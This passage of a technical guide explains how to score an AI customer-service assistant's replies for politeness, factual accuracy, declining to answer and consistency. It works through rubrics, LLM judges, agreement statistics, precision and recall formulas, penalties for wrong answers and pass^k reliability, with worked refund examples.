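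Studies of polite and rude prompts measure how the user's tone affects a model's responses, not how polite those responses are. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) gave five models prompts in different tones and found that polite ones raised the average quality of the responses by up to 11%. This result is useful to someone writing prompts, but a shop can't use it to judge whether its assistant is polite to customers.

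### Face and the four strategies

Much of the research on politeness builds on a theory that the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in a 1987 book. Its central idea is face, a person's public self-image. Requests, criticisms and refusals threaten face, and speakers choose among four broad strategies for dealing with the threat. An assistant that handles refunds could use any of them to ask for a missing receipt.

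| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on-record | Says it directly | "Send the receipt." |
| Positive politeness | Builds rapport | "Thanks for telling us so quickly! Send the receipt and we'll sort this out together." |
| Negative politeness | Plays down the imposition | "Sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly send the receipt?" |
| Off-record | Hints | "There doesn't seem to be a receipt with this order." |

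"Positive" and "negative" don't mean good and bad here. In the theory, a speaker chooses a strategy based on who has more power, how well the two people know each other, and how large the request is. The four strategies are therefore a poor scale of politeness. "Send the receipt" is fine as step 2 of a list of instructions, and a hint can be more irritating than a plain request.

Counting polite phrases doesn't work well either. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked people and three models to write feedback on performances such as a presentation. The models used more negative politeness than people did, including hedges, even when the speaker was supposed to have liked the performance. Human evaluators preferred the models' feedback in 66% of comparisons, but the preferred and rejected responses did not differ significantly in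 their mix of strategies. A program that counted hedges would probably have rated the models as more polite without explaining why evaluators preferred their feedback.

### Ways of scoring it

The most direct way to score politeness is to ask people to rate it. An early large example is the Stanford Politeness Corpus, which Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues published in 2013. They collected requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and had people rate each one. They then looked for wording that went with high and low ratings, such as hedges and signs of deference.

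Ratings like these can train a classifier, a program that learns from scored examples to predict the score of a new text. A classifier takes little computing power to run and normally gives the same text the same score. But it learns patterns in its examples that may not hold for other kinds of text. A classifier trained on requests between Wikipedia volunteers may misjudge a shop's refusal of a refund, so an evaluator should compare its scores with human ratings of the shop's own replies before relying on it.

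A judge needs only a description of each score, like the 1-to-5 politeness scale for the refund assistant, and no training examples. Such descriptions often cover more than politeness. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single 1-to-5 score for "dialogue quality" in customer service at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The score covers empathy, natural wording, whether the reply shows an understanding of the question, and whether it offers help without being asked. A low score could therefore mean that a reply was cold or that it showed a misunderstanding of the question. Even the refund scale includes some empathy, because a reply must show concern for the customer's problem to score 5.

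The last method is a set of yes/no checks, such as "acknowledges the problem" and "does not blame the customer". Contact centres already assess their staff this way. Mayilvaghanan's team used 30 questions of this type, including whether the agent greeted the customer and whether the agent acknowledged their concern.

### How far judges match people

Raw agreement between a judge and a person can look better than it is. Suppose two markers each call 90% of replies polite, choosing at random. They will agree on 82% of them, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

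kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two markers agreed on 91% of replies, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The correction matters for politeness because few chatbot replies are openly rude, so markers who rate most replies as polite will often agree by chance.

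Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most recent test of a judge in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, a study of AI agents playing Werewolf. In this party game, players try to work out who is secretly on the other side. A model rewrote players' statements in each of Brown and Levinson's four strategies, then two researchers and the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, identified the strategy in each statement. The team also tested the judge on 135 remarks from Zhao and Hawkins's feedback data.

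| Material | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf statements | 43 | 91% | 0.88 |
| Feedback on performances | 135 | 70% | 0.59 |

The first set was easier. The team started with 52 statements but left out the nine on which the two researchers disagreed, which were probably the hardest. Most of the statements had also been written to display one particular strategy.

The second set included 14 indirect remarks, and the judge identified only one. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing information. The people who labelled the feedback knew what the speaker really thought, while the judge was given only the remarks. For example, "It was interesting" could be sincere, but it is an evasion if the speaker privately gave the performance 0 out of 3.

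That explanation is plausible, but it covers only part of the gap. At 70% agreement, the judge made about 40 mistakes, and the missed hints account for 13 of them. The judge recognised all 31 blunt remarks, so the other 27 or so mistakes must have been on remarks labelled as positive or negative politeness. Some of the labels may also be debatable, since two models produced them and Zhao and Hawkins then checked and corrected them by hand.

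Both figures are about which strategy a statement uses, so they don't show that a judge can tell a 3 from a 4 on a politeness scale.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers related evidence from customer service, although it concerns empathy rather than politeness. It describes an assistant at the British bank NatWest that talks to customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments, and sends each case to the right team. The bank's experts answered yes/no questions about the assistant's conversations, and GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as judge. The judge agreed with the experts 76 to 92% of the time on objective criteria, such as whether the facts were right and whether the closing summary was faithful. (The results section gives the lower figure as 79%.) They agreed only about 60% of the time on empathy and on whether the conversation might frustrate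 a customer.

For a yes/no question, 60% agreement is very low. If the judge and the experts had each said yes to 75% of the conversations, they would have agreed on 62.5% by chance. Atreya and colleagues don't give kappa or report how often two experts agreed with each other, so the judge may have been poor or the questions too vague to answer consistently. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models. Atreya and colleagues suggest having people check emotionally sensitive cases, which seems sensible.

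ByteDance's results look much better. On 200 replies, the judge's scores for dialogue quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.870 with those of human experts, and the averages were close, at 4.06 and 4.11. This is compatible with the NatWest result because the ByteDance score covers many qualities besides empathy, and a judge can rank replies well by detecting which ones are based on a misreading of the question.

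People also agree more easily on some parts of politeness than on others. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, two people coded the same responses and agreed with a kappa of 0.91 on whether the model explicitly apologised, but only 0.58 across all four features they coded. Raters can check for an apology directly in the text, which is a good reason to ask "Does the reply apologise for the delay?" instead of "Does the reply show empathy?", as long as the narrower question covers what the shop cares about.

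Yes/no checks are not perfectly stable. When Mayilvaghanan's team changed only how polite the agent's wording was, an average of 6.93% of verdicts flipped across 18 judge models. Some of that is ordinary inconsistency. Claude 4 Sonnet flipped 1.33% of its verdicts when nothing in the transcript changed, compared with an average of 5.41% over all the types of change tested. These figures count flips in both directions, so they don't show that more polite wording earns better marks.

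Showing the judge old feedback about the agent, such as "needs more empathy", had a much larger effect, flipping 16.44% of verdicts. An evaluator should therefore keep a system's earlier scores out of the judge's instructions.

### Other languages and cultures

There is little direct evidence on whether judges score politeness equally well in different languages. *No Universal Courtesy* found that the effect of a polite prompt varied between English, Hindi and Spanish, but it did not test judges' politeness scores.

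The contact-centre study gives some indirect evidence, since its questions covered the agent's performance generally and politeness was only part of that. Changing an agent's name to suggest a different ethnicity flipped 6.02% of verdicts. When the team also added cultural or linguistic cues, such as a few Spanish words for a Hispanic agent, the figure rose to 9.71%. For religion, it rose from 6.25% with a name alone to 9.24% with phrases such as "Inshallah" or "God bless". The team checked that the rewritten transcripts kept their meaning, so the agent had done the same job in both versions.

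Rubrics also reflect the manners of the place where they were written. One of ByteDance's rubrics rewards "affectionate forms of address like 'Dear'", which many British shoppers would find odd from a chatbot. Spanish and Hindi have formal and informal words for "you", which a rubric written for English would not need to cover. A shop that serves several countries should have local speakers write the descriptions for each score and rate a sample of replies, because a translated rubric may miss what customers in each country consider rude.

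### A minimum, and sometimes a maximum

Every extra correct point in a reply helps the customer, but extra courtesy brings less and less benefit once a reply is civil. Since a rude reply does harm, a minimum score suits politeness better than a rule that always rewards a higher score.

Suppose the shop sets its cut-off for politeness at 0.50, which corresponds to a 3, "neither courteous nor rude". Reply 2 is curt but passes with 0.55, and the customer gets an almost fully accurate answer. Reply 1 is far more polite, but that doesn't make it any more accurate.

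Reply 2 passed narrowly. If its five ratings had totaled one point less, the average would have dropped from 3.2 to 3.0 and the reply would still have passed. If they had totaled two points less, the average would have been 2.8, or 0.45, and it would have failed.

Another advantage of a cut-off at this level is that the judge only has to separate neutral replies from impatient ones. It doesn't have to decide whether a reply shows enough concern to earn a 5. That would mean judging empathy, which the NatWest judge did badly. A bank dealing with fraud victims may still want to require a 4, but it should expect to need more human checking.

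Giving politeness a weight works less well than setting a minimum score for it. In the ByteDance rubric that rewards "Dear", accuracy has a weight of 5 and a friendly tone 3, while the item on preaching, sarcasm and insults has a weight of −1. If a shop added up weights like these, an accurate reply could insult the customer and still score well. The yes/no version of the refund rubric has the same weakness, so the shop should require every reply to pass the question about insults.

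Too much politeness can also be a fault, especially when it hides the message. A customer whose refund has been refused, for example, needs to be able to tell that from the reply. In the Werewolf study, one player's direct accusation was rewritten as "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." Both researchers thought the meaning had survived in only 1 of the 13 indirect rewrites, though they often disagreed about whether meaning had survived, so the exact figure is uncertain.

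A maximum on the politeness score wouldn't solve this, because a 5 on the refund scale describes a good reply. Excessive politeness needs separate checks. ByteDance's rubrics include some, such as a limit of one emoji per response and a penalty for soothing a customer who hasn't shown distress. For the refund assistant, two questions would cover most cases: "Does the reply state the decision in plain words?" and "Does the reply apologise no more than once?"

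## Scoring factual accuracy

A refund reply can give the right return deadline but the wrong postage cost, and leave out how long the money takes to arrive. To grade its accuracy, evaluators either split the reply into separate claims and check each one against a source, or list what a good answer to that question must contain and check the reply against the list.

### Splitting a reply into claims

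*FActScore* (2023) introduced a method of checking claims that later work followed. A model splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. "You have 30 days to return the kettle for a full refund" contains two, the deadline and the size of the refund. A checker then checks each fact against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and the score is the share of facts that the source supports.

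*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind this: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, the source doesn't contradict itself, and every fact matters equally. A shop that checks replies against its own returns policy can probably accept the first two. The third is wrong for refunds, because a mistake about the deadline can cost the customer the full purchase price.

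FActScore's way of extracting facts suited biographies, but two methods from 2024 handle a wider range of texts. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) covers other subjects and checks claims with Google searches. *VERISCORE* extracts only verifiable claims, so it would skip "We value your custom".

Models now split responses into claims well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misreported the response, and another 13 were hard to understand alone, usually because of wording such as "he" in place of a name. The right size for a claim is less settled. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites research in which the best size depended on the model doing the checking, so an evaluator should test the splitter and the checker together.

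Checking every claim separately is slow and expensive. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trained one model to extract and check claims in a single step. This combined task is difficult, and GPT-4o found no verifiable claims in about 29% of the texts when prompted to do it. *ElementCheck* (2026) reduces the need to split text into claims by checking factual elements within each sentence. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models for professional research, describes a simpler way to reduce the work, which is to check several claims against the same document in one request.

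### Unsupported claims and false claims

A claim that the source doesn't support may still be true. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) therefore uses three labels: supported, contradicted and not supported. The paper tested six fairly small or old models on three sets of prompts, and "not supported" was the most common label for every model on every set. On biographies, only 14.1% of the best model's claims were supported. This low figure probably reflects gaps in the retrieved evidence as well as the model's mistakes.

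The refund assistant contradicts the policy if it tells a customer the deadline is 60 days when the policy allows 30. If it says "The courier usually comes before noon", that may be true, but the assistant had no basis for saying it if neither the policy nor the order record mentions it. Both are faults, and the shop would want to know which one its assistant has made.

*Thomson* gives an example of an unsupported detail. A model summarised an English court document about lay helpers for people without a lawyer. The summary said courts may let these helpers speak for someone "in exceptional circumstances", but the document set no such condition. With this and another unsupported detail, the summary scored 0.71 for factuality, compared with 0.94 for one that kept closer to the document.

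### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a reply's claims that are true or, in practice, supported. Recall is the share of the needed facts that the reply includes. "You can return the kettle" has perfect precision but low recall, because it leaves out the deadline, cost and address. FActScore measures only precision, and its developers acknowledge that a model can score higher by writing less.

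Recall is harder to measure because someone has to decide what the reply should have contained. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a complete list of expected facts as infeasible for long, open-ended answers. SAFE's developers got around this by choosing a number, K, of supported claims that counts as enough. With S supported and N unsupported claims:

precision = S / (S + N)

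recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reply with 18 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones has a precision of 18 / 20 = 0.90. If K is 30, its recall is 18 / 30 = 0.60 and its F1@K is 2 × 0.90 × 0.60 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.72. This is lower than the ordinary average of 0.75 because the formula pulls the result towards the lower of the two figures. A reply with no supported claims gets 0.

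The score depends heavily on K. With K at 20, the same reply would score 0.90. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the tested models' responses, so adding a few models that make more claims per response can raise K and lower the other models' recall. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead.

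F1@K also gives credit for true but irrelevant claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five ways of training models to be more factual. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. The choices of evidence source, K and judge each changed the results more than any of the training methods did. F1@K may still be useful for comparing models on long general-knowledge answers under fixed conditions. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a refund reply passes, because the assistant could reach K by adding true but irrelevant claims, such as the shop's opening hours.

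Jafari and colleagues replace K with actual facts. They retrieve documents about the question, extract facts from them, and have a judge rate each fact from 1 to 5 on how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic. They combine the two ratings into an importance weight. Suppose a refund reply needs the deadline (weight 1.0), the postage cost (0.75) and the option of an exchange (0.25). A reply that covers only the cost and the exchange has an ordinary recall of 2 / 3 = 0.67. Its weighted recall is lower, at (0.75 + 0.25) / 2.0 = 0.50, because it leaves out the most important fact.

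The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall. Its results support this for biographies and for a set of mixed web prompts, where GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%. On the third set, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. I would not rely on the general conclusion, but the results are a good reason to measure both precision and recall.

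### Criteria written for the question

When an expert has written a good answer, the evaluator can take the needed facts from it. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) did this for 224 questions about US law, using a method called DeCE. Attorneys had written a reference answer to each question and divided it into required information and helpful extras, such as supporting cases.

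DeCE scores recall and precision separately. For recall, a model turns the required information into criteria, about four per question, and a judge checks whether the response meets each one. For precision, a model splits the response into elements, such as a legal rule or a cited case, and the judge checks whether the whole reference answer supports each one.

To combine the two, the team used F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight:

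F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

With a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.60, F2 is 0.64, lower than the F1 of 0.72 because F2 gives more weight to recall, the lower of the two figures. The team then used Pearson correlation to compare scores from several methods with scores from legal experts. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line.

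| Method | Correlation with experts' F2 |
|---|---|
| BLEU, which counts shared phrases | 0.12 |
| One overall score from a judge | 0.35 |
| RAGChecker, which compares claims and weights them equally | 0.38 |
| G-Eval, asked for precision and recall | 0.42 |
| GPTScore, asked for precision and recall | 0.48 |
| DeCE | 0.78 |

DeCE's correlation with the experts was 0.80 for recall and 0.69 for precision. The experts had scored the two separately, which may have favoured DeCE over the single overall score. But G-Eval and GPTScore also reported precision and recall, with the same judge model and reference answers, and did much worse. RAGChecker's result suggests that splitting a response into claims isn't enough either. The most likely explanation for DeCE's advantage is that its criteria came from the question and separated what was required from what was merely helpful.

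The evidence is limited, though. The experts' separate scores covered 20 questions answered by five models, and only one expert scored each response, so we don't know how closely two experts would have agreed. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also long out of date.

DeCE probably understates precision. A legal question often has several valid authorities, and a response loses points for citing a valid one that the reference answer omits. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median recall of about 1 and a median precision of about 0.42, but this doesn't mean that more than half of what it wrote was false. Yu and colleagues suggest having experts review the authorities that are often marked false and add the valid ones to the reference answer.

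Writing the criteria took little expert time. Experts reviewed all 979, changed 11.95%, discarded 0.7% and added another 2.0%. Some of the changes allowed for alternative precedents. Chen and colleagues cite a similar advantage for question-specific rubrics in marking code, where they did far better than generic ones.

*Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) splits a reference answer into scoring points and weights them by importance. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) labels points in legal answers as correct, incorrect, irrelevant or missing. Its "precision" is the number of correct points divided by the number of correct plus irrelevant points, so incorrect points don't lower it. Precision scores from different methods may therefore measure different things, so it helps to check their formulas before comparing them.

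The refund assistant's accuracy score also uses criteria written for the question. Reply 1's score of 0.60 doesn't show whether the eight checklist points it failed were wrong or missing. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on company filings, labels an answer "partial" if it is sound but lacks key information, and "incorrect" if it contains a factual error. The shop could similarly record each point as "correct", "missing" or "wrong".

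### What a share of true claims hides

Suppose a reply contains 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true. The expected precision is 98%, but the chance that all 20 claims are true is 0.98^20, or about 67%. On average, about 330 of every 1,000 such replies would contain at least one false claim.

For 95% of these replies to be wholly correct, each claim would have to be true about 99.7% of the time. Mistakes often come in groups, since an assistant that misreads the policy may get several details wrong. At the same average precision, more replies would be free of errors than if mistakes occurred independently, but the bad replies would be worse. An evaluator should report the share of replies with no false claims alongside the average precision.

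One false claim can matter more than ten true ones, because the customer may act on it. Replies 2 and 4 each meet 19 of their 20 points. If a reply left out how to print a label, the customer could ask again, but if it gave a deadline that was a month too late, the customer could lose the refund despite the 19 correct points.

Severity weights make serious errors lower the score more than minor ones. Suppose the deadline has a weight of 6 and the other 19 points have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 25. A reply that gets only the deadline wrong scores 19 / 25 = 0.76 instead of 0.95. A reply that misses three minor points, as reply 3 might, scores 22 / 25 = 0.88 instead of 0.85, so it now ranks higher.

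The direction of an error can matter too. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that overstating a lift's capacity is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study. Similarly, a stated deadline that is too late is worse for the customer than one that is too early.

Even with weights, a reply that contains a serious error can pass if it makes enough correct points. If the shop won't accept that, it can list errors that fail a reply regardless of what else is correct, such as giving a deadline later than the real one or promising a refund that the policy rules out. ("Combining the criteria into one verdict" covers rules of this kind.) The list should stay short, because each extra item gives the judge another chance to fail a good reply by mistake.

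### Declining to answer

Sometimes the assistant can't know the answer, for example when a customer asks whether the courier has lost a parcel and the order record doesn't show it. Kalai and colleagues argue that models can avoid false answers in such cases by declining to answer. Right-or-wrong marking gives no credit for declining.

Three-way grading marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Here are two invented assistants that received the same 100 questions:

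| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 55 |
| Incorrect | 40 | 10 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 35 |
| Share of all questions correct | 60% | 55% |
| Share of attempted questions correct | 60% | 85% |
| Correct minus incorrect | 20 | 45 |

A scores higher on ordinary accuracy even though it misinforms four times as many customers. Kalai and colleagues report a similar result for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined more often and made far fewer errors.

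Counting only attempted questions creates the opposite problem, because a model can improve its score by declining difficult questions. Amatya and colleagues found this with a model trained using KnowRL. Its SimpleQA score rose from 2.00 to 5.71, but it declined most of the questions, and the metric excluded refusals. An evaluator should therefore report how often a system declines, and should fail the refund assistant for declining a question that the policy plainly answers.

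### Penalties for wrong answers

A deduction for wrong answers makes guessing costly without rewarding a model for declining everything. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence target, t, along with the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. At t = 0.5 the deduction is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3, and at 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for a target of 0.75, which is a slip. The 2026 version has 3.)

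The formula makes answering worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above t. Call that chance p. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Declining scores 0, so answering pays when this is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The left side expands to p − pt − t + pt. The two pt terms cancel, leaving p − t > 0, or p > t.

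When the confidence threshold t is 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining to answer scores 0. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. A model that is 70% likely to be right loses an average of 0.2 points by answering, so it should decline.

An equivalent scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. It has the same break-even point and suits a rubric whose scores run from 0 to 1. If t is 0.75, an offer to have a colleague check would earn 0.75, provided the assistant couldn't know the answer.

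Many exams have used deductions like this, including earlier versions of the American SAT, but most language model benchmarks haven't. Of the ten popular benchmarks in the 2025 paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Telling the models that they would lose 1 point for a wrong answer raised all four average scores, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro. The models declined more often as the stated target rose, but at deductions of 3 and 9 points all four still had negative scores, so each would have done better by declining every question.

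The team also tried reducing errors by having the model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed (see "Scoring consistency" for more on agreement between repeated answers). When the prompt didn't mention scoring, this method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a 1-point deduction, the method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. These models are about a year old, but the conflict between accuracy and caution comes from the scoring rule, so it will affect newer models too.

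Developers also use penalties for wrong answers in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes TruthRL, which deducts 1 point for a wrong answer and so teaches a model to answer when it is more than 50% confident. A fixed deduction teaches only one level of caution. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty.

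Customers don't normally tell a chatbot how sure it should be, so the shop would have to put the target in the assistant's instructions. Three-way grading also has no category for a hedged answer such as "I think it's 30 days, but please check". If the assistant answers four points in a longer reply and declines a fifth, it is better to grade each point separately than to call the whole reply "not attempted".

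### Benchmarks that deduct for wrong answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in fields including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above 0. On the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is larger than the difference in scores.

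Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. Carbon's reported "hallucination rate" is higher, at 11%, because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model did not get right.

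A 1-point deduction corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, which is low for answering customers' questions about their money. With a 3-point deduction, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2 if their answers stayed the same, but they might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated the larger deduction.

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a benchmark of legal work that Artificial Analysis also runs, is stricter. Three judges mark each document against a rubric, and the evaluation checks it against the source documents for hallucinations. A document that meets every criterion but contains one material hallucination gets no credit.

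## Scoring consistency

Evaluators use "consistency" to mean that a reply agrees with a source, that it doesn't contradict itself, or that it matches the model's other answers to the same question. A reply can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others, so a rubric has to specify which one it scores.

### Three meanings

| Meaning | What the evaluator compares | How the refund assistant could fail |
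|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a source | A reply and a document | The policy allows 30 days, and the reply says 60 |
| No contradiction | Parts of one reply or conversation | "You have 30 days. Your kettle came 20 days ago, so you're too late." |
| Same answer each time | Several replies to one question | One customer is told 30 days and another 14 |

In *SummEval* (2020), a widely used study of how to evaluate summaries, consistency means agreement with a source. Its raters scored news summaries from 1 to 5 on relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) defines SummEval's consistency for its judges as factual alignment with the article and instructs them to penalise invented facts. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes coherence as how well the sentences work together. A summary that repeats a contradiction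 in the article could therefore get full marks for consistency.

*TRUE* (2022) turned SummEval's scores into passes and fails with a very strict cut-off, counting a summary as consistent only if all three expert raters gave it a 5. The refund rubric covers agreement with the returns policy under accuracy rather than consistency.

In its second meaning, consistency requires that a reply not contradict itself. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of false and unfounded model output, defines internal contradiction separately from factual accuracy. Contradictions are a particular problem in long texts. *Lost in Stories* (2026) has models write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, uses a checker to find pairs of conflicting passages, and scores each story by its number of errors relative to its length.

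In a conversation, conflicting statements can be several messages apart. *RankJudge* (2026) creates flawed conversations to test judges, and some of the contradictions are deliberately subtle. For example, a model calls something the primary factor and later calls it one of several factors. A judge needs the whole conversation to catch this, but no outside source.

Finding no contradiction in a reply is weak evidence that it is true. As *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) points out, many factual errors don't contradict anything else in the output. A reply that says only "You have 60 days to return it" is consistent even if the number of days is wrong.

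The refund table uses the third meaning, with ten rewordings of each question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) use "consistency" for repeats of an identical task and "robustness" for changes such as rewording. This distinction helps identify why answers vary. If the assistant's answers vary across ten wordings but not across ten repeats of one wording, the wording is probably the problem.

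### Why one reply can't have this score

Reply 4's consistency score of 0.40 describes how the assistant handles that question across its answers. Readers can't infer the score from reply 4 alone, because it doesn't show the other answers that disagree with it.

This method can give a wrong reply a higher score than a right one. Counting reply 4, which is correct, the evaluator has eleven answers. Five of them agree with one another (reply 4 and the four that match it), and six disagree with those five. Suppose all six give the same wrong deadline. If the evaluator had started with one of them, five of the other ten answers would have matched it, for a score of 0.50, which is higher than reply 4's score.

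A pass rule that rejects reply 4 for its consistency therefore rejects a nearly faultless text. The developer still has good reason to act on the score, because the next customer to ask may well get a different answer. Rewriting reply 4 wouldn't help that customer, so the developer has to fix the assistant, perhaps by making it look up the deadline every time.

A consistency requirement therefore fits best in the test of the whole system, with a minimum for each type of question. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting these minimums before running the tests. A shop can also apply a minimum to individual replies if it generates ten extra answers each time. A low score is then best treated as a reason for a person to check the reply, since it doesn't establish that the reply is wrong.

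Ten answers also give only a rough estimate. If four of the ten match, the true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 69%.

### Two ways to measure repeated success

Two measures are common when an evaluator can mark each answer right or wrong. Both start from p, the probability that the system gets a particular task right on one run.

The first is outcome consistency, which Rabanser's team uses. The variance of a right-or-wrong result is p(1 − p), and it is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a score from 0 to 1:

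outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k.

| Chance of success on one run (p) | Outcome consistency | Chance that all 8 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | almost 0 |
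| 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Outcome consistency is the same at a success rate of 0.1 as at 0.9, so a system that is reliably wrong scores well. The measure is designed to be separate from accuracy and therefore can't serve as a pass mark by itself. Pass^k counts only successes, so it combines accuracy and consistency in one number.

Two assistants can be equally accurate but differ in outcome consistency. For example, assistant A always gets the same six of ten questions right and the other four wrong, while assistant B has a 60% chance of getting each question right. Both are right 60% of the time, but A has an outcome consistency of 1.00 and B has 0.04. The owner of A can send the four questions A gets wrong to staff, but the owner of B can't tell which customers will get a wrong answer. The evaluator has to calculate outcome consistency for each question and then average the results, because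 putting the overall 60% into the formula gives 0.04 for both assistants.

The measure is imprecise with few runs. With five runs, a single failure lowers a task's score from 1.00 to 0.36. Chance also raises the average score. A system that passed or failed each run on a coin toss should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.20.

### What pass^k shows about current models

Pass^k became popular through τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at its retail tasks, but the figure for eight successes out of eight was only 25%. The model is long out of date, but newer ones have a similar gap. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran its auditing tasks eight times:

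| Model | One run | All eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 look identical on a single run, but GLM-5.2 succeeds in all eight runs on about one task in six, while Kimi K3 does so on almost none. GLM-5.2 also does better than GPT-5.6 Terra over eight runs, although its single-run score is much lower.

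Evaluators can't work out pass^k from average accuracy, because tasks differ in difficulty. Opus 5.5 averaged 0.69, and 0.69 to the eighth power is about 0.05, but its pass^8 was 0.44. If a model always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest, its average and its pass^8 are both 0.50, while the same calculation gives 0.004. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also warns that runs may not be independent even on a single task.

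*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of them at least once, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for average success, at 58.3%, and second for succeeding 20 times in a row, at 46.9%. The ranking for 20 successes in a row is more relevant to a shop that lets its assistant reply without a person checking.

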